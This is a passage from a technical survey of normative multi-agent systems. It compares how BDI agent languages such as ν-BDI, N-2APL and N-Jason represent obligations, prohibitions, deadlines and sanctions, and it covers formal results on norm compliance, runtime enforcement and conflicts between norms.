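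The interpreter then evaluates sanction rule sr1, which creates a fine unless Alice is in an emergency. She isn't, so the interpreter adds the fact sanction(alice, fine(20)). This fact and another, extra(10), activate norm n2, and Bob has two seconds to fine Alice 20 × 10 = 200. The example ends there unless Bob misses the deadline, in which case sr2 creates a sanction that removes him from the system.

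If Alice had been in an emergency, her obligation would still have become unfulfilled, but she would not have been liable to a fine. Alechina, Dastani and Logan instead define a norm as a condition, an obligation, a deadline and a sanction, so every violation brings the sanction. Separate sanction rules let the designer take circumstances into account and use the same rule for several norms, which helps in Yan and colleagues' other example, a laboratory plant that fills yogurt bottles.

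The interpreter only works out which sanctions are due. Some agent or part of the environment has to carry them out, as Bob does in the example.

Alice's obligation to achieve b(0) ends when she misses the deadline, so a single NPL(s) obligation can't represent the unpaid tax. The designer could add a sanction rule that records the tax as overdue and a second norm, activated by that record, obliging the taxpayer to pay it. But the new obligation would need a deadline too, and missing it would cause the same problem.

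### Can an agent undo a violation?

Oren and colleagues treat violation as a state that an instance of a norm can enter and leave. An obligation is violated whenever its normative condition is false. When the instance expires, it counts as fulfilled if the condition is true at that moment, and otherwise as unfulfilled.

In the repair contract, the normative condition is that either the seven days are not yet over or the company has repaired the car. The instance expires when the company repairs the car. The printed formula has the normative condition where the expiration condition should be, but the intended reading is clear from the accompanying text.

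The car arrives, and the condition is true for the first seven days. Then the deadline passes with the car still broken, so the condition becomes false and the obligation is violated. This activates a second norm, which obliges the company to pay a fine. The company pays but still has to repair the car. When it does, the condition becomes true again and the obligation expires as fulfilled.

NPL(s) would classify the same late repair as unfulfilled. Oren and colleagues prefer their version for contracts because the company must still do the repair and the penalty can depend on how long the violation lasts. If the customer wants only the fine after seven days, the designer can extend the expiration condition so that the obligation expires as unfulfilled when the deadline passes.

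Their definition has two drawbacks. The final status "fulfilled" doesn't show that the repair was late, so a monitor has to check the earlier states to find out. And the obligation to pay the fine counts as violated as soon as it arises, because its condition is that the company has already paid. To avoid this, the designer would have to set a period for paying the fine, as for the repair.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk keep one record of the obligations in force and another of violations. An overdue tax appears in both. When the taxpayer pays, the obligation disappears from the first record, but the violation stays in the second permanently. Of the three treatments, this seems the best for the tax, because the taxpayer still owes the money after the deadline, and paying it doesn't change the fact that it was late.

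### Repeated activation

An activation condition can stay true for a long time or become true again before the agent has complied. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk compare two cases. In the first, people must leave a building within ten minutes if the alarm rings, and the alarm keeps ringing. If every moment of ringing replaced the old obligation with a new one, the deadline would always be ten minutes away. In the second, a loudspeaker announcement tells everyone to leave within ten minutes, and is repeated two minutes later. The deadline then arguably moves from minute 10 to minute 12.

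The designer distinguishes the two cases by stating which norms block or cancel which others. The alarm norm blocks itself, so no new obligation arises while the first is in force. The announcement norm cancels itself, so the new obligation replaces the old one. To prevent endless postponement, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk require every chain of shifted deadlines to be finite. They prove that if norms cancel only themselves, any obligation the agent never fulfils will eventually count as violated. They also prove that their full set of rules for obligations assigns exactly one set of obligations to each history, so two monitors with the same information will always identify the same obligations as in force.

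Prohibitions raise a similar problem. Alechina, Dastani and Logan treat an instance of a prohibition as ended once the agent violates it, unless the norm activates again. Suppose a ban on phone calls activates when a passenger boards. The first call violates the ban and ends it, so the passenger can make a second call without another violation. If the ban instead activates whenever the passenger is on board, it comes back into force after the first call.

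### Overlapping instances

Two instances of the same norm can also be in force together. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk mention a person who has two weeks to pay a 50-euro fine and receives a second 50-euro fine before that deadline. Their system can distinguish the two obligations by deadline. But when an aim becomes true, the system removes every obligation with that aim, whatever the deadline. If both aims are "pay 50 euros", a single payment ends both obligations.

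Under the definition of an achievement obligation in *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021), the required state must likewise occur after each trigger and no later than the deadline, but one occurrence can serve for several triggers. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) describe a related difficulty with the contract language CL in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. CL can easily express that if someone borrows a book, a book should eventually be returned, but matching several loans with their returns is hard.

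The remedy is to include the instance's identity in its aim, as in "pay fine 17". The substitution that Oren and colleagues use does part of this automatically, because each car at the repair shop gets its own obligation. But two repair orders for the same car would produce identical instances, so the norm also needs a variable for the order.

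## How were agent programming languages extended to handle norms?

Designers have added norms at different points in the BDI reasoning cycle. Normative AgentSpeak(L) edits the plan library before the agent looks for a plan. NoA and ν-BDI check the plans available for a goal, while N-2APL and N-Jason select the plans that fit into the agent's schedule. Where norms enter the cycle determines whether a forbidden plan is still available when the agent compares its options.

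Several of these designs build on AgentSpeak(L), an older BDI language, or on Jason, a widely used interpreter for it. Neither has a built-in way to reason about norms. The JaCaMo platform, which connects Jason agents to a model of their organisation, sends an agent an event when the agent has a new obligation. But Winikoff and colleagues point out that JaCaMo has no mechanism for reasoning about the obligation, so the programmer has to write one.

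### Editing the plan library

Normative AgentSpeak(L), which Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck published in 2009, handles norms by changing the agent's plan library. The agent receives norms as perceptions and can ignore them or act on them. When an obligation comes into force, an agent that acts on it adds a plan for fulfilling it. To act on a prohibition, the agent finds and suppresses the plans in its library that would violate it. These changes last until the norm expires. The rest of the interpreter does not have to process norms, because it selects plans from the edited library.

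This editing is coarse. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues point out in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that a norm in this language can refer only to one very specific instance of a plan or to all of its instances. If a plan evacuates people from a flooded area and some of the possible destinations are unsafe, the designer would have to write a separate ban for each unsafe destination or suppress the whole plan.

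Editing the library also prevents the agent from weighing a suppressed plan against the sanction in an emergency, although it can still ignore a norm from the start. Winikoff and colleagues therefore classify the language as unable to support intentional violation.

### Filtering or labelling the options

NoA, the Normative Agent architecture of Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman, leaves the agent's plan library unchanged and applies norms to the plans the agent draws from it. Obligations take the place of goals, so the agent looks for plans that would fulfil them. Prohibitions limit which of those plans it may use.

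In the first version, the agent excluded forbidden actions before deliberating. In *Informed Deliberation During Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2006), the agent instead labels its options, so it knows which ones conflict with its norms but can choose them anyway. It still needs some way to decide whether a violation is worthwhile.

NoA is hard to assess because its designers described it in diagrams and ordinary English, and used Java code to define what each construct does. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that the examples come from a "blocks world", a standard toy problem about stacking blocks, and that nobody had reported any testing or proved that the mechanisms always terminate.

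### Annotating plans with constraints

ν-BDI makes norms more precise by attaching conditions to the values in a plan. (The Greek letter nu stands for "norm" and sounds roughly like "new".) The first version, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, adds these conditions to the individual steps of each plan.

In their example, the plan for a flooded area X is to isolate it, evacuate everyone to area Y and reroute traffic through area Z. If area 3 is unsafe, the ban on evacuating people to unsafe areas adds the condition Y ≠ 3 to the evacuation step. If area 2 is unsafe, an obligation to reroute its traffic through a nearby area adds 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5 to the rerouting step. The agent combines the conditions from all the steps, so it can tell before starting whether a choice of areas would violate a norm.

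The number of checks grows with the number of plans, the length of the longest plan and the number of norms in force. For 50 plans of ten steps and 20 norms, the agent makes 10,000 checks.

The published rule for prohibitions contains an error. It negates each part of a condition separately and requires all the results to hold. A ban on evacuating to areas 3 to 5 would therefore require the area number, Y, to be both less than 3 and greater than 5, which is impossible. Joining the negated parts with "or" fixes the error.

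More fundamentally, annotations can't detect a missing step. If a plan never reroutes traffic, the obligation adds no condition to it, and the plan passes the check. Meneguzzi and colleagues also found strict compliance inadequate, because some goals can't be achieved without violating a norm. They therefore added a second selection method, which ranks plans by the benefits of success and compliance minus the penalties for violation.

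### Simulating plans in ν-BDI

The 2015 version of ν-BDI replaces the annotations with a simulation. When an event occurs, the agent does the following:

1. It lists every plan that responds to the event, with every combination of values that satisfies the plan's context condition.
2. It makes a copy of its beliefs and applies the plan's actions to the copy one at a time.
3. After each action, it updates the norm instances and records which ones the plan has fulfilled or violated.
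4. It gives each option a score and adopts the one with the highest score.

The score of an option p is:

utility(p) = baseUtility(p) + (f × fw) − (v × vw)

Here baseUtility is the value of achieving the goal, f is the number of norms fulfilled, and v is the number violated. fw and vw are the weights given to each fulfilment and each violation.

Meneguzzi and colleagues apply this to a flood in area 1, the only high-risk area of the five. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to area Y and deploy emergency services from area Z. Y and Z must be low-risk areas, and Y must have a lower number than Z, which leaves six possible pairs.

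Two norms apply:

- The agent must not evacuate people to an unsafe area.
- Once a high-risk area is empty, the agent must deploy emergency services there from one of the next three areas.

In the model, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the ban now covers evacuation to area 2. Emptying area 1 then activates the obligation, which the agent can fulfil from areas 2, 3 or 4. The base utility is 0 and both weights are 1.

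| Option | Evacuate to | Deploy from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to deploy from nearby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

Options 1 to 3 send people to area 2, which is unsafe. Options 3, 5 and 6 bring the emergency services from area 5, which is too far away. Only option 4 avoids both problems, so the agent evacuates people to area 3 and deploys the emergency services from area 4.

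However, the only emergency worker in the example, Lee, is in area 3, so deploying from area 4 sends nobody and leaves area 1 unsecured. Option 4 still counts as fulfilling the obligation because, for a norm about an action, the definitions only require the plan to contain that action. The scores would be correct if areas 4 and 5 also had workers. Under the published facts, only option 1 sends any help, and it moves people into an unsafe area first.

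The designer can correct this by assigning a base utility of 3 to a plan that actually secures area 1. Option 1 then scores 3 and beats option 4, so the agent violates the ban to get help to the flooded area.

The designer can also make the agent stricter by setting both the base utility and the weight for fulfilment to 0. Any violation then makes the score negative, so the agent can reject an option at the first violation. A less strict setting would cap the number of violations.

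One limitation is that every violation has the same weight. Breaking a minor reporting rule counts as much as moving people into danger, and fulfilling two minor norms can outweigh one serious violation. The simulation also assumes that actions always succeed, which is a strong assumption in a flood.

Meneguzzi and colleagues write that they tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and that the computation needed to reason about norms stays "within reasonable bounds". They report no running times or other measurements, and they leave a detailed analysis of the added complexity to future work. The number of options could become a problem, since four low-risk areas produce six options but a hundred would produce 4,950. The agent could avoid some of the computation by simulating identical steps, such as isolating area 1, only once.

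### Scheduling obligations in N-2APL

ν-BDI compares different ways of responding to one event. It doesn't consider whether the agent has time for everything else it has to do. N-2APL, an extension of the BDI language 2APL, was designed for that problem. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, illustrate it with an agent that has agreed to review papers for a conference.

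An obligation has the form ⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩. If condition c holds, agent ι must bring about o before deadline d, or else incur sanction s. For the reviewer:

- c: the conference is collecting reviews and has assigned the paper to this reviewer.
- o: the reviewer has returned the review.
- d: the conference starts notifying authors, for example at 5 p.m. on Friday.
- s: the reviewer is on a blacklist.

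A prohibition has the same form, with F in place of O, but the agent incurs the sanction each time it violates the norm. For example, an author who keeps submitting papers over an eight-page limit might have each one rejected without review.

A separate program representing the organisation checks c and sends the agent an event when the obligation comes into force. The agent then adds o to its goals, with d as the deadline. The agent's only motive for fulfilling an obligation is to avoid the sanction, and the goal's priority depends on how important that is. For example, returning a review late to a major conference damages the agent's reputation more than returning one late to a small workshop, so the conference review has a higher priority.

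The programmer also gives each plan a duration and marks some plans as atomic, which means that no two atomic plans can run at the same time. Reviewing a paper is atomic because it requires the agent's full attention. Eating lunch and taking a train are not atomic, so the agent can do both while it reviews a paper.

A set of plans is feasible if it meets three conditions:

1. Every plan π can finish by its deadline. In symbols, ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π), where ne is the time at which the plan will next run, et is its total duration, ex is the time it has already run and dl is its deadline.
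2. No two atomic plans overlap.
3. If an atomic plan is already running, no other atomic plan starts until it has finished.

To build a schedule, the agent takes its plans in order of priority, starting with the highest, and does the following for each:

1. It drops the plan if it would violate a prohibition with a higher priority.
2. If the plan is not atomic, the agent starts it immediately, provided that it can finish in time.
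3. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it among the atomic plans it has already accepted, in order of deadline. It keeps the new plan only if all of them can still meet their deadlines.

Suppose it is noon and the reviewer has a family emergency that will take three hours and can't wait. The reviewer also has two reviews to write, which take two hours each. Review 1 is due at 5 p.m. and review 2 at 6 p.m., but missing review 2 carries the more serious sanction. The agent schedules the emergency from noon to 3 p.m. and review 2 from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m. It then tries to insert review 1 before review 2, because review 1 is due earlier. Review 2 would then finish at 7 p.m., an hour late, so the agent drops review 1 and accepts the sanction. If the emergency took only two hours, the agent could finish both reviews on time.

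### What keeps the scheduling tractable?

Alechina and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a "preference-maximal" set of plans. If the agent leaves out a plan that would have been feasible by itself, that plan either clashes with accepted plans of equal or higher priority or violates a prohibition of equal or higher priority. They call an agent that commits to such a set "norm-aware rational". The procedure's running time grows at most with the square of the number of plans.

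This standard is weaker than finding the best possible set. Suppose three reviews are equally important, and a long one clashes with each of two short ones. The agent may accept the long review first and miss both short ones, when it could have missed only the long one. Finding the best set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even when all the plans have the same deadline, the task includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

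The most important assumption is that priorities are ordinal, so they rank goals and sanctions without measuring how far apart they are. Avoiding one serious sanction takes precedence over avoiding any number of lesser ones. Once the agent has accepted a plan, no combination of less important plans can justify removing it, so the agent never has to compare combinations. But this also means the reviewer would miss ten workshop reviews to return one for a major conference. With numerical penalties, the agent could judge that ten small sanctions are worse than one large one, but finding the best set of plans would be intractable.

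Several other restrictions are also necessary:

- Prohibitions have no deadlines. If a ban ended at 3 p.m., the agent would have to consider delaying a forbidden plan until then. Scheduling tasks that each have an earliest start time and a deadline is also NP-complete.
- A plan is either atomic as a whole or not at all. It can't contain one atomic part, because the agent would have to fit that part around the steps before it.
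- Atomic plans can run alongside non-atomic ones, and actions in the outside world can run in parallel. If actions had to take turns, the duration of each plan would depend on the others.

The agent must also know how long each plan takes. This assumption is reasonable for a machine that repeats the same task, but less so for an agent that reviews papers. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may drop an obligation it had time to fulfil or start work on one it can't finish in time.

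N-2APL also drops an obligation once its deadline has passed, because the agent will incur the sanction anyway. This is reasonable for a conference review that is no longer needed, but not for an unpaid tax, which is still owed after the deadline.

### Unknown norms in N-Jason

An N-2APL agent learns of its obligations while running, but its programmer has to anticipate what those obligations will require. In *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) designed N-Jason for agents that encounter norms their programmers did not foresee. N-Jason extends Jason with optional deadlines and priorities for events and durations for plans.

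An obligation arrives as a message that names an event, a deadline and what happens on violation, which determines the priority. The interpreter processes it in three stages:

1. Event reconsideration: the agent turns the event into a goal and searches its library for plans that respond to that goal. If it finds any, it adds the obligation to its list of events.
2. Option reconsideration: the agent selects one of these plans whose context condition holds.
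3. Scheduling: the agent considers its intentions in order of priority, and keeps those that can meet their deadlines and don't violate a prohibition of equal or higher priority.

For example, an N-Jason agent with a plan for delivering parcels could respond to a new obligation to deliver medicine, if the obligation names the same kind of delivery event, even if the programmer wrote nothing about medicine or obligations. But if no plan responds to the event, the agent can't comply, because N-Jason only reuses existing plans.

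When a plan and a prohibition have equal priority, N-Jason drops the plan, whereas N-2APL carries it out. N-Jason also handles only norms about events, so it can't process a norm about a state of affairs, such as keeping a room below a certain temperature.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting behaviour may surprise the programmer. They also leave detecting some violations to future work. If the scheduler drops an obligation for lack of time, the agent doesn't detect that it will violate a norm, so it can't warn anyone.

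### Priorities that depend on circumstances

N-2APL assumes that the priority order stays fixed while the agent runs. *Normative KGP Agents*, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni, uses conditional priorities instead. KGP ("Knowledge, Goals, Plan") is a logic-programming model of agents. An agent's roles give it obligations and prohibitions, which it turns into social goals alongside its personal ones. Rules of the form "if c holds, this goal takes priority over that one" then determine which goals it pursues.

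In one example, John has £600 and wants to buy a £500 computer, but he also has to pay a £150 parking fine. He is £50 short of affording both. A socially responsible John pays the fine and might upgrade his old computer with a cheaper hard disk instead, while an irresponsible John ignores the fine and buys the new computer.

In a second example, John wants to extend his house and plant a large tree. One norm requires him to inform the local authority about the extension, and another forbids him to block his neighbour's view. John could obey the first norm, which takes little effort, but break the second by planting the tree anyway. BOID's "social" and "selfish" agent types can't distinguish between norms in this way on their own.

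### Norms without a new language

All the designs so far require a special interpreter or a modified one, which is an obstacle for programmers who already use a standard platform. Winikoff and colleagues write norms as ordinary goals and plans, so that an unmodified version of Jason can run them. For the train example, the programmer does the following:

1. Turn the ticket rule into a goal with three plans. One plan violates the rule and does nothing, one buys a ticket, and one does nothing because the rule doesn't apply.
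2. Link this goal to the train plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. If only the station sells tickets, the link has to come after the agent arrives there.
3. Describe the relevant effects of each plan, such as its speed and cost.
4. Add a condition to each plan so that the agent selects it only if no other usable plan is preferable.

Programmers handle a prohibition on an action similarly, by replacing each occurrence of the action with a goal that lets the agent choose whether to perform it.

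This method can insert a step into an existing plan. Winikoff and colleagues compare it with earlier work, including Normative AgentSpeak(L), N-2APL, N-Jason and ν-BDI, and don't credit any of these with that ability. An agent that can only choose among complete plans can't comply with the ticket rule if none of its plans for taking the train includes buying a ticket.

Changes to the norms affect only small parts of the program. To exempt people aged 65 or over outside peak hours, the programmer changes the definition of a paying passenger. To require holders of concession tickets to carry a card as proof, the programmer adds a goal with four plans, because a passenger can violate the rule by having no ticket or a concession ticket without the card.

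Winikoff and colleagues implemented the example in Jason and listed the agent's choice in six situations. They have not yet measured how much the extra reasoning slows the agent down or tried a larger system. The programmer has to find the right place for each link by hand. Each norm consists of plans, so to handle a new norm while running, the agent would have to add plans to its own program. They leave this to future work.

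The table compares the designs. "New norms" refers to norms that were not in the agent's program when it started.

| Design | Norm types | Deadlines | Sanctions | New norms at run time | Deliberate violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | Obligations, prohibitions | Expiration conditions | Not considered | Yes | No, although the agent can ignore a norm altogether |
| NoA | Obligations, prohibitions, permissions | Expiration conditions | Not weighed | Yes | Only in the later version |
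| ν-BDI (2015) | Obligations, prohibitions | Expiration conditions | One weight for all violations | No, only new instances of known norms | Yes, if the score is higher |
| N-2APL | Obligations, prohibitions | Clock times, for obligations only | Ranked by importance | Yes, if the agent has a suitable plan and a ranking for the sanction | Yes, for a goal or norm of higher priority |
| N-Jason | Obligations and prohibitions about events | Clock times | Expressed as a priority number | Yes, if an existing plan fits | Yes, for an intention of higher priority |
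| Normative KGP | Obligations, prohibitions | Time limits on goals | Treated as new obligations, such as paying a fine | Yes, as roles change | Yes, depending on the priority rules |
| Norms as goals in Jason | Obligations, prohibitions on actions | None | Included in the effects of violating | No | Yes, if the agent prefers the effects |

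## When can an agent be guaranteed to comply with norms it adopts at run time?

An agent is certain to comply with its norms only if it never reaches a situation in which everything it could do next, including waiting, would violate one of them. The languages in the previous section offer little proof that an agent will avoid such situations, and N-2APL's result only concerns which plans fit into a schedule. A robot that joins a new rescue team or household may meet combinations of norms that nobody has tested. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) shows what can be proved about compliance in such cases. It assumes that the agent has already decided to obey, so the only question is whether it can.

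### Turning a norm into checks on single steps

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states by adding operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. An LTL formula is therefore true or false of a whole run of a program.

In their example, a rescue robot that enters a room must send the other agents a message before it leaves:

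□(enter → (send before leave))

The box means "always". Checking this formula directly would require the whole run, so they use an existing method to break it into rules about one state or two consecutive states. The method adds a marker for "waiting":

1. If the robot has just entered the room, it has not just left it.
2. If it has just entered, it has either just sent the message or is waiting.
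3. If it is waiting, its next action is not leaving.
4. If it is waiting, then at the next step it has either sent the message or is still waiting.

Rules of this form can ban an action, require an action at the next step, or put two actions in order. They can't require the agent to do something eventually, and they can require only actions, not states of affairs.

### The two transition rules

The agent's own program proposes actions as if there were no norms. Two transition rules then determine what the agent does:

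1. If any proposed action complies with all the norms, the agent takes one that does.
2. If none of them complies, the agent may take any other action that it can perform and that does comply.

This is one way the rescue robot's run could go:

| Situation | Waiting? | Program proposes | Complies? | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has just entered the room | Yes | Search | Yes | Search |
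| It has searched the room | Yes | Leave | No | Send the message |
| It has sent the message | No | Leave | Yes | Leave |

The second transition rule, not the robot's program, supplied the message. The rule could equally have supplied "wait", a special action that leaves the world unchanged and that no norm can forbid.

*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) presents an earlier version in which the agent could insert only actions that some norm might require. The agent could then get stuck when its norms banned everything its program proposed but did not yet require anything else. The looser rule solves this, but it makes the agent continue performing arbitrary compliant actions after its program finishes, even if it has no norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that the agent could wait instead, but they leave this out for simplicity.

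### Weak and strong compliance

If no action complies with the norms, the agent stops. An agent is weakly compliant if every action it takes before stopping satisfies the norms. Any agent that follows the two transition rules is weakly compliant with any set of norms, because neither rule permits a violating action.

This guarantee is of little use when stopping is a failure. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a care robot that must immediately leave the patient's room when the family enters and immediately hold a device when the physician asks. If both happen at once, the robot can stop and remain weakly compliant, but the family and the physician would each say it had broken their rule.

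Under strong compliance, stopping counts as a violation. Every step of every infinite run must satisfy the norms, and at least one run must exist. No agent can comply strongly with every set of norms, because some sets are contradictory and others require actions the agent can't perform.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that some agent could strongly comply with a set of norms exactly when the norms are satisfiable together with a few basic constraints, such as taking only one action at a time. The care robot's two norms meet this weak condition, because a robot that never faces both demands at once would obey them. The result doesn't show whether a particular robot will face both.

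A second theorem does apply to particular agents. An agent strongly complies with its norms if and only if none of its runs contains a state in conflict. A state is in conflict when every way of continuing from it involves at least one of these problems:

- Practical conflict: the norms require an action that the agent can't perform.
- Prohibition conflict: one norm requires an action that another forbids.
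- Obligation conflict: the norms require two different actions at the same time.

The proof shows that if at least one continuation is free of conflict, a compliant action exists and the transition rules let the agent take it. If every continuation has a conflict, the agent has to stop, which is a violation. The theorem therefore reduces a question about infinite runs to a search for conflicts among the states the agent can reach, but it doesn't provide a procedure for that search.

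### Safe norms

Some norms can't produce a conflict, so any agent can strongly comply with them. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues identify three kinds:

- Bans on actions are safe because the agent can always wait.
- Duties to act at the next step are safe if the agent can perform the action whenever the duty arises and no two duties arise together.
- Orderings of the form "this action before that one" are safe because the agent can put off the second action.

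The first two kinds are not always safe together. If a care robot must hold a device on request but must not hold anything while it is being cleaned, a request during cleaning causes a conflict. Orderings are safe because an agent can comply by taking neither action, which makes the guarantee less useful. The rescue robot could wait in the room forever, without sending its message or leaving, and still be strongly compliant.

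An agent could use these categories to test a new norm before adopting it. The transition rules can apply the norm from the next step, but the theorems concern a fixed set of norms, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues do not define how the set changes during a run.

### Walking into a conflict

The transition rules consider only the next step. Suppose a delivery robot is in a hospital corridor at night. It can reach a patient through a ward or, more slowly, across a courtyard, and it has two norms:

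- In the ward's doorway, sound a warning next.
- During quiet hours, do not sound a warning next.

The robot's program proposes going through the ward because that route is shorter. The robot moves to the doorway, which complies with both norms because it makes no noise. In the doorway, the first norm requires a warning and the second forbids it. Waiting would violate the first norm, so the robot has no compliant action and stops. If it had checked one step further ahead, it could have taken the courtyard route.

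Van Riemsdijk and colleagues left out lookahead because it requires more computation, and the amount can be large. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study "guards", which allow only those next states from which the system can still comply. In one of their examples, the wrong first step leads unavoidably to a violation two steps later. They show that for some norms a guard must look as far ahead as the longest path that never repeats a state. If a norm only bans certain states, the designer can list the dangerous states in advance, and a guard then needs to look only one step ahead.

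Even unlimited lookahead isn't enough to enforce every norm perfectly. If an agent must do something eventually but has no deadline, a guard that permits every finite delay also permits the agent to delay forever. To prevent this, the guard has to rule out some delays that the norm allows.

### What can agents still achieve under the norms?

A designer may want to know whether agents can still do their work once a set of norms applies, and what penalties they would face for violations. *Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) answers this by model checking, in which a program tests a property against every possible run of a system. Its norms have the same four parts as those of N-2APL.

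Adding norms to a system is a "normative update". The procedure has three steps:

1. Unfold the system into a tree of all its possible runs, since violations depend on the history.
2. Label each violating state with the sanction for the norm it violates.
3. Delete every run that violates a regimented norm.

The designer can then check a formula such as E^≤Z F φ, which is true if there is a run on which φ eventually becomes true and the sanctions stay within the bound Z. The bound lists each sanction as many times as the agent may incur it, and it covers the whole run, including sanctions incurred after φ becomes true.

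In the hospital example, suppose the robot incurs sanction a if it enters the ward without a warning, and sanction b if it makes noise during quiet hours. With a bound of zero, it can reach the patient by the courtyard route, which violates no norm. If someone locks the courtyard, the robot can reach the patient only if the bound allows one a or one b, since it must either enter silently or sound the warning. The designer therefore learns before deployment that any robot that has to reach the patient must violate a norm if the courtyard is locked.

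The same notation can be used to test whether norms deter bad outcomes, by checking whether agents can reach an undesirable state without exceeding a given bound. In a version for several agents, the test is whether a group has a strategy that succeeds within the bound whatever the others do. A positive result shows only that a suitable run or strategy exists. Strong compliance is stricter because it covers every run the agent might produce.

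For a single agent, Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but every known method can take exponential time. For several agents, they prove that the problem is in PSPACE, and their 2018 survey in Villata's collection describes both versions as PSPACE-complete. Without sanction bounds, checking a formula of the underlying single-agent logic takes time proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the formula.

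Much of the difficulty comes from tracking which norms are in force. With 20 norms, the same physical state could occur with more than a million combinations of active and inactive norms. Alechina and colleagues mention an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the sanction bound but polynomial in the number of states and transitions, so it suits large systems with small bounds. Finding suitable norms is harder than checking given ones. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) proves that synthesising norms to secure an objective is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

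### Unpredictable surroundings and other agents

The theorems on strong compliance assume that each action has one known result and that the agent's stored state matches the world. If the hospital robot's clock is wrong and it sounds a warning at night, its stored states still satisfy the norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave other agents and the environment to future work. In their model, waiting never changes the state of the world, so the family can't arrive while the care robot waits.

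Synthesis does not assume that results are predictable. It computes a strategy that satisfies an LTL formula, usually one about finite runs (LTLf), whatever the environment does. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) classifies the problem as 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If no strategy can guarantee success, *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses "best-effort" strategies, which no other strategy can improve on without doing worse against some behaviour of the environment. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) instead looks for a strategy that guarantees as many of several specifications as possible. These methods concern specifications in general, but they could also apply to norms written in the same logic.

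When there are several agents, *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) lets each agent's designer state what the others will do. Synthesis is again 2EXPTIME-complete, but it happens in advance, and checking behaviour at run time takes time proportional to the length of the observed history. *VACS* (2026) gives each agent a "shield", a filter that replaces actions that would break its rules. The combined guarantee holds only if the other agents respect their own shields and all agents act in synchronised rounds.

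Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, model norms as changes to the actions available to agents. In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient, and removing one robot's ability to move left keeps them off a warm balcony until they have delivered it. Checking the effect of a given change takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a suitable change of limited size exists is NP-complete. Checking is harder (Δ₂ᴾ-complete) in an extension that represents what the agents know, for instance when a robot is unsure which medicine it is handling. If a set of bans would remove every action a robot has in some state, the robot keeps them all.

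Normative update also assumes that every violation is sanctioned, which requires perfect monitoring. Criado's *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* drops the assumption that observation is unlimited and uses no resources, and proposes a monitor that chooses which resources to deploy.

A proof about a model may not hold for the program that runs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes AJPF, a tool that exhaustively checks the code of agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen. AJPF can prove, for example, that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal, but the belief could still be false. AJPF checks the code before the agent runs, so a norm that arrives later would require a new check.

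### Does the formula mean what the norm means?

All these proofs also depend on a faithful translation of the norm. The 2013 version of the rescue norm applies whenever the robot is in a room it has surveyed, even after it has sent the message. If the robot then does anything else before leaving, such as moving rubble, the formula requires it to send the message again. The 2015 version avoids this if "enter" is true only at the moment of entry.

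Governatori argued in 2015 that LTL is unsuitable for real norms. In his example, nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation, but destroying the data unread excuses the violation. Nobody may collect medical information unless collecting personal information is permitted. His LTL version accepted a run in which someone collected medical information illegally. In their survey, Alechina and colleagues trace the error to his translation of "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Their three LTL formulas correctly classify every run as compliant, excused or in violation. LTL can therefore express the example, but even an expert can easily choose the wrong formula.

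*ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a language model to translate written policies into LTL rules. This saves labour, but a proof based on those rules applies to the written policies only if the translation is accurate. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) leaves norms in plain language and uses a language model to judge reported behaviour, scoring 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for none. This avoids the translation into logic, but the score does not prove compliance.

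## How does an agent find and resolve conflicts between norms?

An agent finds a conflict by checking whether two of its norms can apply to the same act at the same time. It can then narrow or drop one of the norms, or rank them and follow the higher-ranked one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues defined conflicts by the states an agent can reach, but the methods below detect them from the norms themselves.

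### Kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | A pilot must fly to an area and must not fly there |
| Obligation without permission or power | A clerk must conduct a wedding but has no legal power to marry anyone |
| Indirect, through parts or side effects of an act | A commander must evacuate people, which involves flying a helicopter, but helicopters must not fly |
| Indirect, through resources | An agent with £600 must pay two bills of £400 |
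| Indirect, through time | A reviewer must finish two three-hour reviews in the next four hours |
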